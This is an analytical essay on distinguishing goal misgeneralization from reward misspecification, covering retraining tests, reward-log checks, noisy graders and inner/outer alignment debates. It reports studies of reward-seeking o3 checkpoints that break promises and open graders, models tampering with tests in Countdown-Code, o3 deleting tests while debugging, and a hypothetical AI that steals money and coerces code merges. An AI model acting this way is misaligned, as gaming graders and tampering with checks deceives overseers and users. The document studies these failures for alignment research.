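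The difference can still affect which agent is deployed if the designers use the reward to choose between checkpoints on new levels. For the corridor agent with starting weights (1.5, −0.5), an early checkpoint, at g = 0.38, finds a coin on the left with probability 0.80, and a late one, at g = 2, goes right with probability 0.97. If the designers score both in corridors with the coin on the left, they will select the early checkpoint under the reward for reaching the coin and the late one under the reward for reaching the right-hand end, even though training was identical. The same can happen when they use scores from new levels to choose a learning rate or to decide when to stop. The proof holds again if the rewards also agree on every transition that goes into such scores.

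### Rewards that a model can read about

Language models can receive information about their reward as text. "Ten points for the coin, wherever it is" and "ten points for reaching the right-hand end" describe different rewards, even if the two rewards are equal on every training level. If the designers put the description into the model's input and change it when they change the reward, the two runs receive different inputs from the first step. The reward function then appears in the proof's line for collecting data, so the induction fails at the first step.

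Research on inoculation prompting shows that such text can matter a great deal. Developers using this technique add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or excuses a bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will behave badly only when the instruction is present. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solved arithmetic puzzles but could also cheat by tampering with the test that checked their answers. The researchers added one sentence to the training prompts: "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Two Qwen models exploited the loophole almost every time when this sentence was present, but almost never once the researchers removed it.

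The wording of the training instructions also affects what the model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers tried to make a model less sycophantic by training it with instructions to praise the user. The trained model praised users less when they gave wrong answers, but it still agreed with those answers.

These experiments vary instructions and do not compare accurate descriptions of two reward functions, so they support the point only indirectly. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and other work that attributes part of the effect to having a fixed training prompt, whatever its content. The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closer to describing the reward. It adds labels about the evaluation to the input so that the model can learn how the desired behaviour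 depends on the kind of oversight. The paper tests this in two deliberately small experiments and claims only initial evidence.

### Models that seek reward

Some models may choose their actions according to what they expect a grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. In one hand-picked transcript, a user asks for an odd number, but a block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number.

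To measure the tendency, they changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents had to include both preferences because a model trained only on what the grader rewards might infer that everyone else wanted the same.

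Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern, as did neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little.

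The late checkpoint's choice clearly depended on what it believed the grader would reward, but the numbers are somewhat uncertain. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, possibly because they made honesty more prominent in general. Models also sometimes recognize such setups as tests.

The result can change if a reward-seeking model can learn about the corrected reward from something other than the rewards it receives in training, such as its prompt, published documents or the grader's code. Without such a source, reward-seeking does not break the proof. If F and I agree on every visited transition, the two runs produce the same weights, and so the same beliefs about what a grader will reward, even in situations that never came up in training. The second model would then fail just as the first did. Højmark and colleagues show a model that added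 irrelevant code to its answer because a grading file in its working environment checked for it. On their reward-seeking evaluations, o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grader in up to a third of samples. If a model reads the grader's code during training, the two runs can diverge even before the rewards do. If it reads the code only in deployment, two identical models may act differently because they have read about different rewards.

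The retraining test can give a misleading result when the model knows what is being rewarded. Suppose such a model breaks promises under a reward for finished tasks, and the designers switch to a reward for honesty. The model mostly stops breaking promises, so the designers conclude from the test that the old reward was the cause. But the model may still be doing whatever it expects the grader to reward, as it did before. Højmark and colleagues warn that honesty of this kind may not last if oversight changes or the model discovers that nobody is watching.

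It is harder to predict what such a model does when it has no information about a reward in deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls the question ambiguous. The model may act as if it were still in training, however strong the evidence to the contrary. Its expectations would then come from training, where F and I agreed, and the failure would remain. Alternatively, the model's other motivations may gain influence once it concludes that it has left training, but those too would be the same after both runs. Redwood Research also describes "influence-seekers", models that aim to be the one a company deploys and would give up reward for that. News of a corrected reward would affect such a model only if the correction also changed what the model had to do to be deployed.

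## What does the test measure, and can it be measured without retraining?

If the designers match the seeds and rule out the exceptions just described, a reward function can affect the agent only through the rewards it gives in training. The retraining test then has three possible results.

| Rewards on visited transitions | Failure after retraining | What the second run adds to a comparison of reward values |
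|---|---|---|
| Agree on all of them | Must remain | Nothing, because the result follows from the agreement |
| Disagree on at least one | Remains | The failure did not depend on the disagreement |
| Disagree on at least one | Disappears | The disagreement made the difference with this seed |

If the two rewards agree on every state visited in training and the failure still disappears after retraining, the training runs differed in something other than the reward, such as the random seed or hardware rounding.

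If the two rewards agree on every visited transition, the test only checks reward values on the training distribution. The designers could have predicted the result by comparing those values, so the second run wasted computing time. If the rewards disagree somewhere, comparing them shows where and by how much, but not whether the agent would still have failed without the difference. In the Keys and Chests maze, for example, nobody could have told from the reward values whether the agent would still hoard surplus keys.

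### What a changed policy proves

By the contrapositive of the induction proof, if retraining with matched seeds produces a different policy, the rewards must have disagreed on at least one transition that the first run visited.

The inference depends on how closely the training runs are matched. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment on two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and the small set of extra weights that training adjusted started out identical. One checkpoint still gained more on average than the other, and its results varied more. A designer who changed both the reward and the starting checkpoint could not tell which had changed the policy.

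An unchanged policy, on the other hand, does not prove that the rewards agreed. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, shows why. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward rᵢ with those of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a tiny constant)

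If a flawed reward gives 1 to all eight answers in a group and the intended reward gives 0 to all eight, the two disagree on every answer. But under both rewards, each answer's reward equals the group average, so every advantage Aᵢ is zero and the algorithm makes the same update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning, reports that such uniform groups are common even when the grading is correct. Two rewards could therefore disagree on thousands of answers and still produce the same model.

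A failure that remains is even weaker evidence, because designers usually look at behaviour rather than individual weights. Two CoinRun agents with quite different weights can both run past the coin.

### Disagreements that matter and disagreements that don't

The best evidence on whether disagreements matter comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program grades a language model's answers, for instance by running tests on its code. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. They repeated the training with deliberately corrupted rewards, then used the correct tests to score every trained model on 90 other problems. This is close to a retraining test, but they compared averages over a few seeds instead of matched pairs of runs.

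The main experiment reversed all the test results for a whole group of answers at once, with probability p. At p = 0.2, the mean score stayed within 0.01 of the 0.890 achieved with correct rewards (1 means every program passed every test). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.029 lower to 0.018 higher, so a somewhat larger loss is possible. Scores fell substantially at p = 0.4.

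The formula for Aᵢ explains much of this tolerance. Suppose that two of eight answers pass. Ignoring the tiny constant, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Reversing the results gives −1.73 and 0.58, exactly the opposite. Averaged over many groups, the advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, this is 0.6A, which pushes the model in the right direction with less force. At p = 0.5, nothing is left. (The limit on how far each update can move the policy makes the relation approximate in practice.)

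Fewer errors can do more harm if they are distributed differently. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for single answers with probability 0.1, the best score was 0.864. It was 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at the same rate, and 0.900 with correct rewards. The single-answer runs used only two seeds, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but counting disagreements alone would not have revealed any gap.

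Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the effect of a grading error depends mainly on whether the model can learn to cause it. Random errors mostly slow learning. But if the grader wrongly accepts answers with some feature that the model can produce at will, training can teach the model to produce that feature and little else. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, an error of this kind cut the success rate from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. Another, which worked only half the time, had no comparable effect because the model did not learn to exploit it.

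Errors in real training data can matter too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for teaching models to turn questions into database queries. The reward depends on whether the model's query returns the same result as a reference query, so a wrong reference makes the reward wrong. One researcher proposed each correction and another verified it, and they corrected 372 examples, or 62 per cent. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. The models' errors were failures of competence, not misgeneralized goals, but the same logic applies as in the table's last row. Comparing the original and corrected references was enough to show that the rewards disagreed, but measuring the effect on accuracy required retraining.

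### Checking the training log

Designers can find out which row of the table they are in without training a second agent:

1. Keep a log of every transition in the first run, with the reward the agent received.
2. Apply the intended reward to each transition in the log.
3. Count the transitions on which the two numbers differ.

One log is enough because the induction proof requires agreement only on the transitions of the first run. If the count of transitions on which the rewards disagree is zero, the designers know that retraining would reproduce the failure, so they can skip it. If the count is positive, they also know where the rewards disagree, which may help them decide whether to retrain.

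For the careless CoinRun designer, the check would compare 200 million pairs of rewards and find no difference. To avoid storing 200 million screen images, the designer could save the level numbers and the agent's moves and replay them later, or compute both rewards during training and store only the differences. The log has to preserve whatever the intended reward depends on, here the coin's position. If the designer used other levels to choose a checkpoint, the log should also include the transitions from those levels.

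Plesner and colleagues made this check during training. In two of their experiments, another language model graded the programs by predicting whether they would pass the tests. The researchers also ran the tests to measure how often each grader was right about the programs produced in training. Both graders recognized more than 90 per cent of the programs that passed, but among the programs each grader accepted, a larger share of the smaller grader's failed the tests. The model trained with the smaller grader reached a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the model trained with the larger one. The grades from the smaller grader kept rising during training while its model's score on the validation problems fell. Each grader graded only the programs of the model it was training, so these figures don't show how the two graders would compare on the same programs.

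The log check covers only what the first run visited. To compare rewards more widely, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance that designers can compute over any collection of transitions, again without training an agent. Their method first removes the effect of potential-based shaping. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over the collection and converts it into a distance:

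D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for two rewards that rise and fall together and 1 for exact opposites. Over the training levels, the coin reward and the careless reward are identical, so ρ = 1 and D = 0. Suppose the same two reward functions are instead compared on transitions from levels with the coin in the middle. If 1 per cent of these transitions reach the coin and another 1 per cent reach the right-hand end, the correlation is about −0.01 and the distance about 0.71.

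Gleave and colleagues developed the distance because they considered it unreliable to judge a reward by the agent it produces. Training takes a lot of computation, and a good reward can look bad if the agent fails to learn. A bad reward can also look good. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B third, the agent still goes to A. The mistake shows only when A is unavailable and the agent goes to C instead of B. A distance of zero does not guarantee identical training runs, because the distance ignores shaping and rescaling. Only the count of exact differences meets the condition of the proof.

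### What a random sample can rule out

It is easy to check a whole log if the intended reward is one line of code. If a person has to judge each transition, the designers may be able to afford only a random sample. Say they check 3,000 transitions and find no disagreement. If the rewards disagree on a share q of the log, the probability of this result is

(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰

which equals 0.05 when q is about 0.001. With any higher rate, a clean sample would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time. The designers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rewards disagree on at most about 0.1 per cent of the log. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the size of the sample. Zhu and Kang used the same reasoning when they found no mistakes in 100 of an AI judge's decisions and put its error rate at no more than 3 per cent.

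An ordinary sample can't prove that the rewards agree, although a single example is enough to prove that they disagree. In a log of 100 million transitions, a disagreement rate of 0.1 per cent means 100,000 disagreements, and the proof requires that there be none. If the log contained exactly one, the designers would have to check 95 million transitions for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Sampling works especially badly when rewards are rare. If CoinRun episodes last about 100 steps, a random sample of 3,000 transitions contains only about 30 on which the agent reaches the coin. Finding no disagreement among those 30 is still consistent with a disagreement rate of almost 10 per cent on such transitions. The designers could concentrate on steps where the original reward was positive, but they would then miss the rare misplaced coins of the earlier bug example, because the careless reward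 gives 0 for touching them.

### InstructGPT and its raters

The check is harder to carry out when the reward comes from people, as it did for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it. About 40 contractors ranked the model's answers, between four and nine for each prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer. During reinforcement learning, the rewards came from this network rather than from the raters. In a test with several such networks, they correctly predicted about 72 per cent of the preferences of the raters they had learned from.

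InstructGPT's advice on committing crimes could come from a misgeneralized goal or from OpenAI's instruction that raters put helpfulness first. In support of the first explanation, Shah and colleagues speculate that training included few harmful questions. For the final evaluation, OpenAI instead told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about" (Ouyang and colleagues). An InstructGPT researcher later guessed that the training rewards for answers to harmful questions had been quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues therefore did not choose between the two explanations.

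The verdict depended on whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal to the harmful answer. If so, the feedback was sound and the model misgeneralized. If not, the model did what the feedback favoured, and the case is specification gaming. With noisy ratings, a small difference in reward can separate the two. OpenAI designed its reward model so that the difference between two answers' rewards represents the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60 per cent of raters had preferred the harmful answer to a refusal, its reward would have been about 0.41 higher than the refusal's. At 40 per cent, it would have been 0.41 lower. The classification changes at 50 per cent, where the rewards would have barely favoured either answer.

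The question about refusals may also concern something that never happened in training. If the model never refused a harmful request during training, and no refusal appeared among the ranked answers, the raters' opinions of refusals could not have affected the resulting model. Retraining therefore could not show whether the raters would have welcomed or hated a refusal, even though the verdict depends on it.

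OpenAI was unusually well placed to run a log check because it had written both sets of instructions. It could have asked raters to rank the same answers again, this time putting harmlessness first, and counted the changes. Its raters agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, so a second rater would have reversed about 27 of every 100 comparisons even under the old instructions. Only changes beyond that baseline would have been evidence of a difference between the two rewards.

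Even a careful count of changed rankings would have settled whether the proof applies only if none had changed, since the same seed would then produce the same reward model. A reward model is trained on all the rankings together, so a few changes can slightly shift its score for almost any answer. To apply the check strictly, OpenAI would have had to train a second reward model on the new rankings and use it to rescore the answers from the reinforcement learning. The two models would almost certainly have scored nearly every answer slightly differently. Because exact agreement is rare with learned rewards, designers learn very little from a simple count of differences. They would have to look at the size of the differences, and probably retrain after all.

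### Automatic graders

Automatic graders are easier to recheck than people, since designers can save the model's answers and run a better grader on them. The results would often be untidy. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a grader by two error rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting correct ones. The studies that Gupta and Joshi survey found that both can be high:

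- Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they miss between 7 and 14 per cent of the correct ones. On general science questions, they miss between 42 and 65 per cent.
- In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were in fact correct. Most had fallen foul of differences in language, formatting or notation.
- A language model that graded answers to a set of mathematics problems accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of the correct ones.
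- The original tests for a set of Python problems accepted 15.3 per cent of the programs that a more extensive set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were really wrong, so the stricter tests made mistakes as well.

Designers can't assume that a published error rate holds for their own training run. Nearly all of these rates come from fixed collections of answers, but a model's answers change as it learns. One grader's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model writing the answers became stronger. A log check avoids this problem if it covers the whole run.

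A retraining experiment can be spoiled if no one checks where the two rewards agree. Shao and others (2025) reported that a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers came within 5 per cent of one trained on correct answers, on a standard mathematics test. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. After a fuller check by language models and people, they removed the problems with such answers, 16.4 per cent of the dataset, and trained again on the rest. The new model scored 9 per cent below the one trained on correct answers. The earlier experiment was meant to compare a correct reward with a completely wrong one, but the two agreed on about a sixth of the problems.

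The people or programs that do the rechecking can disagree too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks whose solutions are graded by hidden tests. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark, so the audit does not measure errors in any reward used to train a model, but it does show how hard it is to decide whether a test is correct. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others let incomplete solutions pass. The reviews differed most on tests that were too lax, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per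 cent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a lower figure, between 15 and 24 per cent, from a separate audit of the whole set. That audit counted tasks that a sound solution could not pass because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow, so part of the gap may come from different definitions of a broken task.

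When real disagreements are rare, even a small error rate in the rechecking can produce more false disagreements than real ones. If two rewards disagree on 0.1 per cent of 100 million transitions, and the rechecker is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the recheck would report about 1.1 million disagreements, of which only about 99,000 would be real. A second recheck of the reported cases would remove most of the false ones if its mistakes were independent of those in the first, but AI graders' mistakes often aren't independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

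## Is the reward or the learned goal at fault when both descriptions fit?

Suppose the log check finds no difference between the coin reward and the careless reward in a CoinRun training run. Two teams could then train from the same seed, one with each reward, and end up with identical networks. In a test level with the coin in the middle, both agents run past it to the right-hand end, which earns 0 points under the coin reward and 10 under the careless reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming by the agent's score on its own training reward. By that criterion, the agent trained on the coin reward shows goal misgeneralization and the agent trained on the careless reward shows specification gaming.

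The two cases differ only in the reward code. Without that code, nobody could tell from the networks and training logs which reward had produced which agent.

Under the formal definition in the same paper, a policy misgeneralizes if it gets low reward in the test and its behaviour there fits a model of goal-directed agents better than a model of undirected devices. The agent model averages over many possible reward functions, weighted by their prior plausibility, and does not treat the training reward differently from the others. Both teams' agents therefore look equally goal-directed, and the same goal, reaching the end of the level, best explains both. The verdicts differ only because of the requirement that test reward be low. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a misspecified reward can produce similar failures if it works well in training and goes wrong only elsewhere.

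### Counting the whole reward function

Shah and colleagues describe the distinction in terms of three objectives. The ideal objective is the good behaviour that the designers have in mind. The design objective is what they actually use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives leads to specification gaming, or outer misalignment. A gap between the design and revealed objectives leads to goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment. In the test levels, the two CoinRun teams compare like this:

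| | Team with the coin reward | Team with the careless reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Reach the coin | Reach the coin |
| Design objective | Reach the coin | Reach the end |
| Revealed objective | Reach the end | Reach the end |
| Where the gap lies | Between design and revealed | Between ideal and design |

Both teams wanted the same thing and got the same behaviour. During training, neither could see a difference between the behaviour it wanted and the behaviour it got, because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" described the agent's behaviour equally well.

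This scheme can handle some cases that a single verdict can't. If the careless team's agent had learned to run to the nearest wall, all three objectives would differ and both faults would be present. Two gaps can also cancel out. In the corridor example, when the constant feature had the value ½, an agent trained to reach the right-hand end went to the coin instead. It scored badly on its training reward but did what the designers wanted. Ngo excludes such cases from goal misgeneralization by requiring the behaviour to be undesirable as well as low-scoring. Otherwise, he notes, a policy could count as misaligned while being aligned with human values overall.

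The whole reward function is worth taking seriously partly because designers write it before training. A colleague could spot the mistake by reading the careless rule, without seeing an agent.

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction between inner and outer alignment, defends a definition of this kind in the comments on John Wentworth's post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). He calls a reward function outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. Unlimited data includes every situation the model could meet in deployment, so the definition doesn't depend on how the model generalizes. The coin reward is outer aligned in this sense because an optimal agent would fetch the coin wherever it was, but the careless reward is not, because an optimal agent would run past a coin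 in the middle of a level.

Wentworth objected that unlimited data does not determine how often each situation occurs. His example is a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. With unlimited data, the same image would appear many times, from patients with and without cancer. If 60 per cent of the patients with that image have cancer at one hospital and 40 per cent at another, the best prediction for the image differs between the hospitals, however much data each has. Hubinger's answer for reinforcement learning was to judge the reward on the environment the model will encounter.

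With that amendment, designers can use the definition to determine whether a reward would be safe to optimize perfectly, but not why a particular policy failed after training on limited data.

### Rewards that nobody gave

It is harder to count the whole reward function when the reward comes from people.

Shah and colleagues tell a hypothetical story about an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers compare its proposals and merge the good ones into the program. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", and during training the best way to do that is to write useful code. Later it hacks into financial systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to merge whatever it submits. (Shah and colleagues say they don't expect events to unfold this way.)

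In a quiz, more than ten full-time alignment researchers classified the failures in two similar stories. In the shorter story, programmers judge every pull request correctly during training, but the deployed AI forces people to spend their days merging useless code. A majority called this outer misalignment. The longer story adds that the AI knew it was in training and wrote useful code only to win the programmers' trust, and almost everyone called this inner misalignment.

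These answers are inconsistent, because the long version is the short one with more detail. Anyone who is sure that the long version is inner misalignment should call the short one inner misalignment too, or at least ambiguous. The survey was small and informal, and people quickly changed their minds in discussion. They may have been reacting to the wording, since the short version focuses on the training process and the long one on the AI's plans.

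The three objectives don't resolve the question either, because the story doesn't specify the design objective. It could be the quality of the code as a programmer judges it, or the click on "merge". The two agreed throughout training, when programmers merged only useful code. But a forced merge of useless code earns nothing if the objective was the programmer's judgement, so the failure is goal misgeneralization. If the objective was the click, the forced merge earns full reward and the failure is specification gaming.

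One reply is that designers can often find out what the reward would have been by running the reward function on the new case, querying the reward model or asking the raters. OpenAI could have asked InstructGPT's raters about refusals that the model never produced. But asking programmers doesn't settle the case of the forced merges, because they would condemn the merges in an ordinary office but click to approve them under threat. Both answers correctly describe the reward people would give under some conditions, and the designers still have to choose the conditions.

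A learned reward model scores every input, but its scores on inputs unlike its training data depend on how it generalized, so it may not settle the choice. Two reward models trained on the same rankings with different seeds might score forced merges differently, and the diagnosis of the agent would then depend on which seed the designers used.

Ngo has a similar worry about judging a failure by the agent's score on the original reward. He thinks using that score makes sense if the test resembles training, as when a Go program moves from playing against an AI to playing against a person, or if the reward is fairly general. When the test differs greatly from training, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward, even for human evaluators. He thinks designers should also be most concerned about these large changes.

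Deployed language models usually receive no reward. In *steve2152's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, Byrnes asks why people say "reward hacking" when OpenAI's o3 model lies or cheats while working for users. The model may have earned rewards by cheating in training, or its training may have been cheat-proof but made it generally ruthless, which later led it to cheat. Users would see the same behaviour either way. In one example, a customer asks o3 to debug some code without cheating, and o3 deletes the tests. If the customer's request is the specification, o3 has failed to meet it.

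*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* proposes deciding which problems the reward function is responsible for and which the training process is responsible for. If a question-answering AI is a general intelligence, its objective is incomplete unless it rules out kidnapping people to get easy questions, but designers of a narrow system feel they shouldn't have to mention kidnapping. Similarly, if the careless CoinRun team had made its reward function responsible only for levels from the training generator, the function would be correct on every level it had to cover. This determines what is at fault in each case, but the answer depends on how the designers agree to divide responsibility, and two teams with identical agents could agree on different divisions.

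### Values that never reached the agent

Even when a reward function's values for unvisited states are known, they may have had no effect on the policy. Both CoinRun teams know what their rules give for a coin in the middle of a level. By the induction proof, neither value influenced the network, though there are exceptions, such as an agent that plans with its written reward. Ngo likewise argues that the cause of the misbehaviour depends on the rewards the policy received in training and on how it generalized from them. The cause can't depend on how anyone scores the misbehaviour in the test environment, because no further training takes place there.

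Suppose the careless team corrects its reward file the day after training ends. The agent is unchanged, but the design objective now matches the ideal one, so the fault seems to have shifted from the reward to the learned goal. Counting only the version used in training would not clearly settle the question, because that version's values for coins in the middle of a level had no effect on the agent either. The team could have written −1,000 or a million for such a coin and got the same agent.

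*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) supports this objection with a different view of training. It argues that designers who think of the reward only as a way to encode what they want lose track of how learning works. The post suggests thinking of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as a chisel that shapes the network. If two rewards agree on every visited transition, they shape the network in the same way.

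The objection rules out only the claim that the flaw in the careless rule caused this failure. The rule is still flawed, and it would be worth correcting before anyone used it on other levels. A classification by design objective can record where the designers made a mistake, but the retraining test was meant to find the cause of the failure, and a mistake that had no effect on the agent can't be the cause.

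The objection also applies to the team with the coin reward. If the learning algorithm's inductive biases caused that team's agent to fail, they must also have caused the careless team's agent to fail, because the two networks formed in the same way.

### Blaming the reward for every changed environment

Wentworth would give both teams the same verdict, because he counts the training environment as part of outer alignment. His example is evolution, viewed as a training process that selects for reproductive fitness. He calls masturbation an inner failure, due to imperfect optimization, because it was available in the ancestral environment and evolution did not remove it, even though it presumably wasted some effort. Birth control pills did not exist then, so wanting them did not reduce our ancestors' fitness. He calls birth control an outer failure, because fitness in the ancestral environment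 was a poor guide to fitness in the modern one.

His general argument starts from the policy that does best in training:

π* = the policy π with the highest expected total reward over the training distribution

If a policy that misbehaves in deployment is optimal in this sense, the training objective gave its highest score to a policy the designers don't want, so outer alignment failed. If it isn't optimal, the optimizer failed to find the best policy. With full optimization, every failure caused by a changed environment is therefore outer misalignment.

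In the training levels of CoinRun, an agent that takes the quickest safe route to the end is optimal under both rewards. If it then ignores a coin in the middle of a test level, this counts as outer misalignment for both teams under Wentworth's argument. The identical agents therefore get the same verdict, as the causal objection requires. But the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, which most researchers treat as a clear inner failure, then counts as an outer one.

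One commenter objected that Wentworth's definition would count almost every failure of a deployed system as outer misalignment, because training environments never match deployment exactly and designers can't simulate every danger. Wentworth replied that training and deployment need not match as long as the architecture can cope with the kinds of change that matter, and he gave methods that learn causal structure as an example. That reply suggests how designers might prevent such failures, but it still puts nearly all of them in one category. Another comment gives the extreme case of attaching a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input. The definition would count this alone as an outer failure, since a system that behaved well only when it saw a 0 would still get a perfect training score.

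Wentworth later added an update that traced much of the dispute to definitions. His opponents treated errors of generalization as inner misalignment by definition, whereas he had counted them as outer. In their terms, he restated his claim as follows:

outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization ⇒ alignment

He thought that their way of dividing the problem was reasonable but that its names were misleading. In the restated version, generalization is a separate condition that the designers can ask about without first deciding whether to blame the reward.

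A commenter in the same discussion used the lava robot from *Inverse Reward Design* to warn against judging rewards on training data alone. Suppose the reward gives +100 for lava, the training map has no lava, and the robot learns to walk through lava whenever it can. If outer alignment means that the reward encourages good behaviour in training, and inner alignment means that the policy behaves well according to the reward, then the system counts as aligned in both senses even as the robot walks into the lava. The careless CoinRun team's system would also count as aligned in both senses, since its reward encourages good behaviour in training and its agent scores full marks in the test.

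The trouble in this example comes from scoring the deployed robot with a reward that the designers had checked only in training, so the example is a weaker reason to count off-training values than it looks. The commenter preferred to ask directly whether the deployed policy behaves well. The robot fails by that standard, whatever the reward gives for lava. The example does show that designers need some standard for behaviour in deployment, but they can use what they want from the robot instead of the written reward.

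### Would more varied training repair the agent?

The values a reward assigns to states the agent never visited in training can help predict the result of retraining, which is a better use for them than explaining the finished policy. If the designers add those states to training and train again, the intended reward should teach the agent to do what they want, while the flawed reward should reinforce the flaw.

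Nobody seems to have published this defence in full, but a comment under Wentworth's post comes close. The commenter imagines mazes whose exit doors are always red in training but sometimes blue elsewhere. Rewarding the agent for reaching red objects would be an outer failure. Even if the reward were for reaching the exit, training could still produce an agent that seeks red objects, which would be an inner failure. The commenter finds the distinction useful because it lets designers discuss whether to change the objective or the data.

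Experiments support the part of the prediction about the intended reward. Langosco and colleagues retrained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. When just 2 per cent of the training levels were changed this way, the agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end in the test, and higher percentages reduced this failure further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied levels prevented the failure.

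Shah and colleagues report a similar repair in another game, Monster Gridworld, where they lengthened the training episodes and kept the reward function the same. The agent gets 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them. In tests of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps experienced times without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

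No published experiment seems to have added randomly placed coins under the careless reward, but the corridor example shows what to expect. After two rewarded moves to the right, the agents trained under reward A (reach the coin) and reward B (reach the right-hand end) both have weights of about (0.58, 1.15). When the coin is on the left, the features are (−1, 2), and both agents go right with probability 0.85. The designers now add corridors like this to the training.

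Under reward A, the agent gets a reward for going left in these corridors. If p is the current probability of going right, each rewarded move adds p × (1, −2) to the weights. The first rewarded move adds 0.85 × (1, −2), which brings the weights to about (1.42, −0.55). The probability of going right, away from the coin, drops from 0.85 to 0.07.

Under reward B, the agent is rewarded for going right, and each rewarded move adds (1 − p) × (−1, 2) to the weights. The first such move brings the weights to about (0.42, 1.45) and raises the probability of going away from the coin from 0.85 to 0.92. The two agents were identical until the new corridors were added. The induction proof then stopped applying, because reward values that had been outside training were now used as training rewards.

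The two CoinRun teams therefore need different fixes. The team with the coin reward can keep its reward and add levels with the coin in other places. The careless team has to correct its reward and add those levels. If it corrects only the reward, it gets the same agent again, and if it adds only the levels, it rewards the agent for running past more coins. For the careless team, the retraining test tries only one of the two necessary changes.

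The comment about the red doors also claims that training under a flawed reward generally can't produce an aligned model. This claim is too strong when every door in training is red, because a network whose inductive biases favoured the shape of doors over their colour could still learn to look for exits. The corridor agent with the feature value ½ similarly went to the coin under reward B. The claim is much more plausible when training includes many blue doors that earn no reward.

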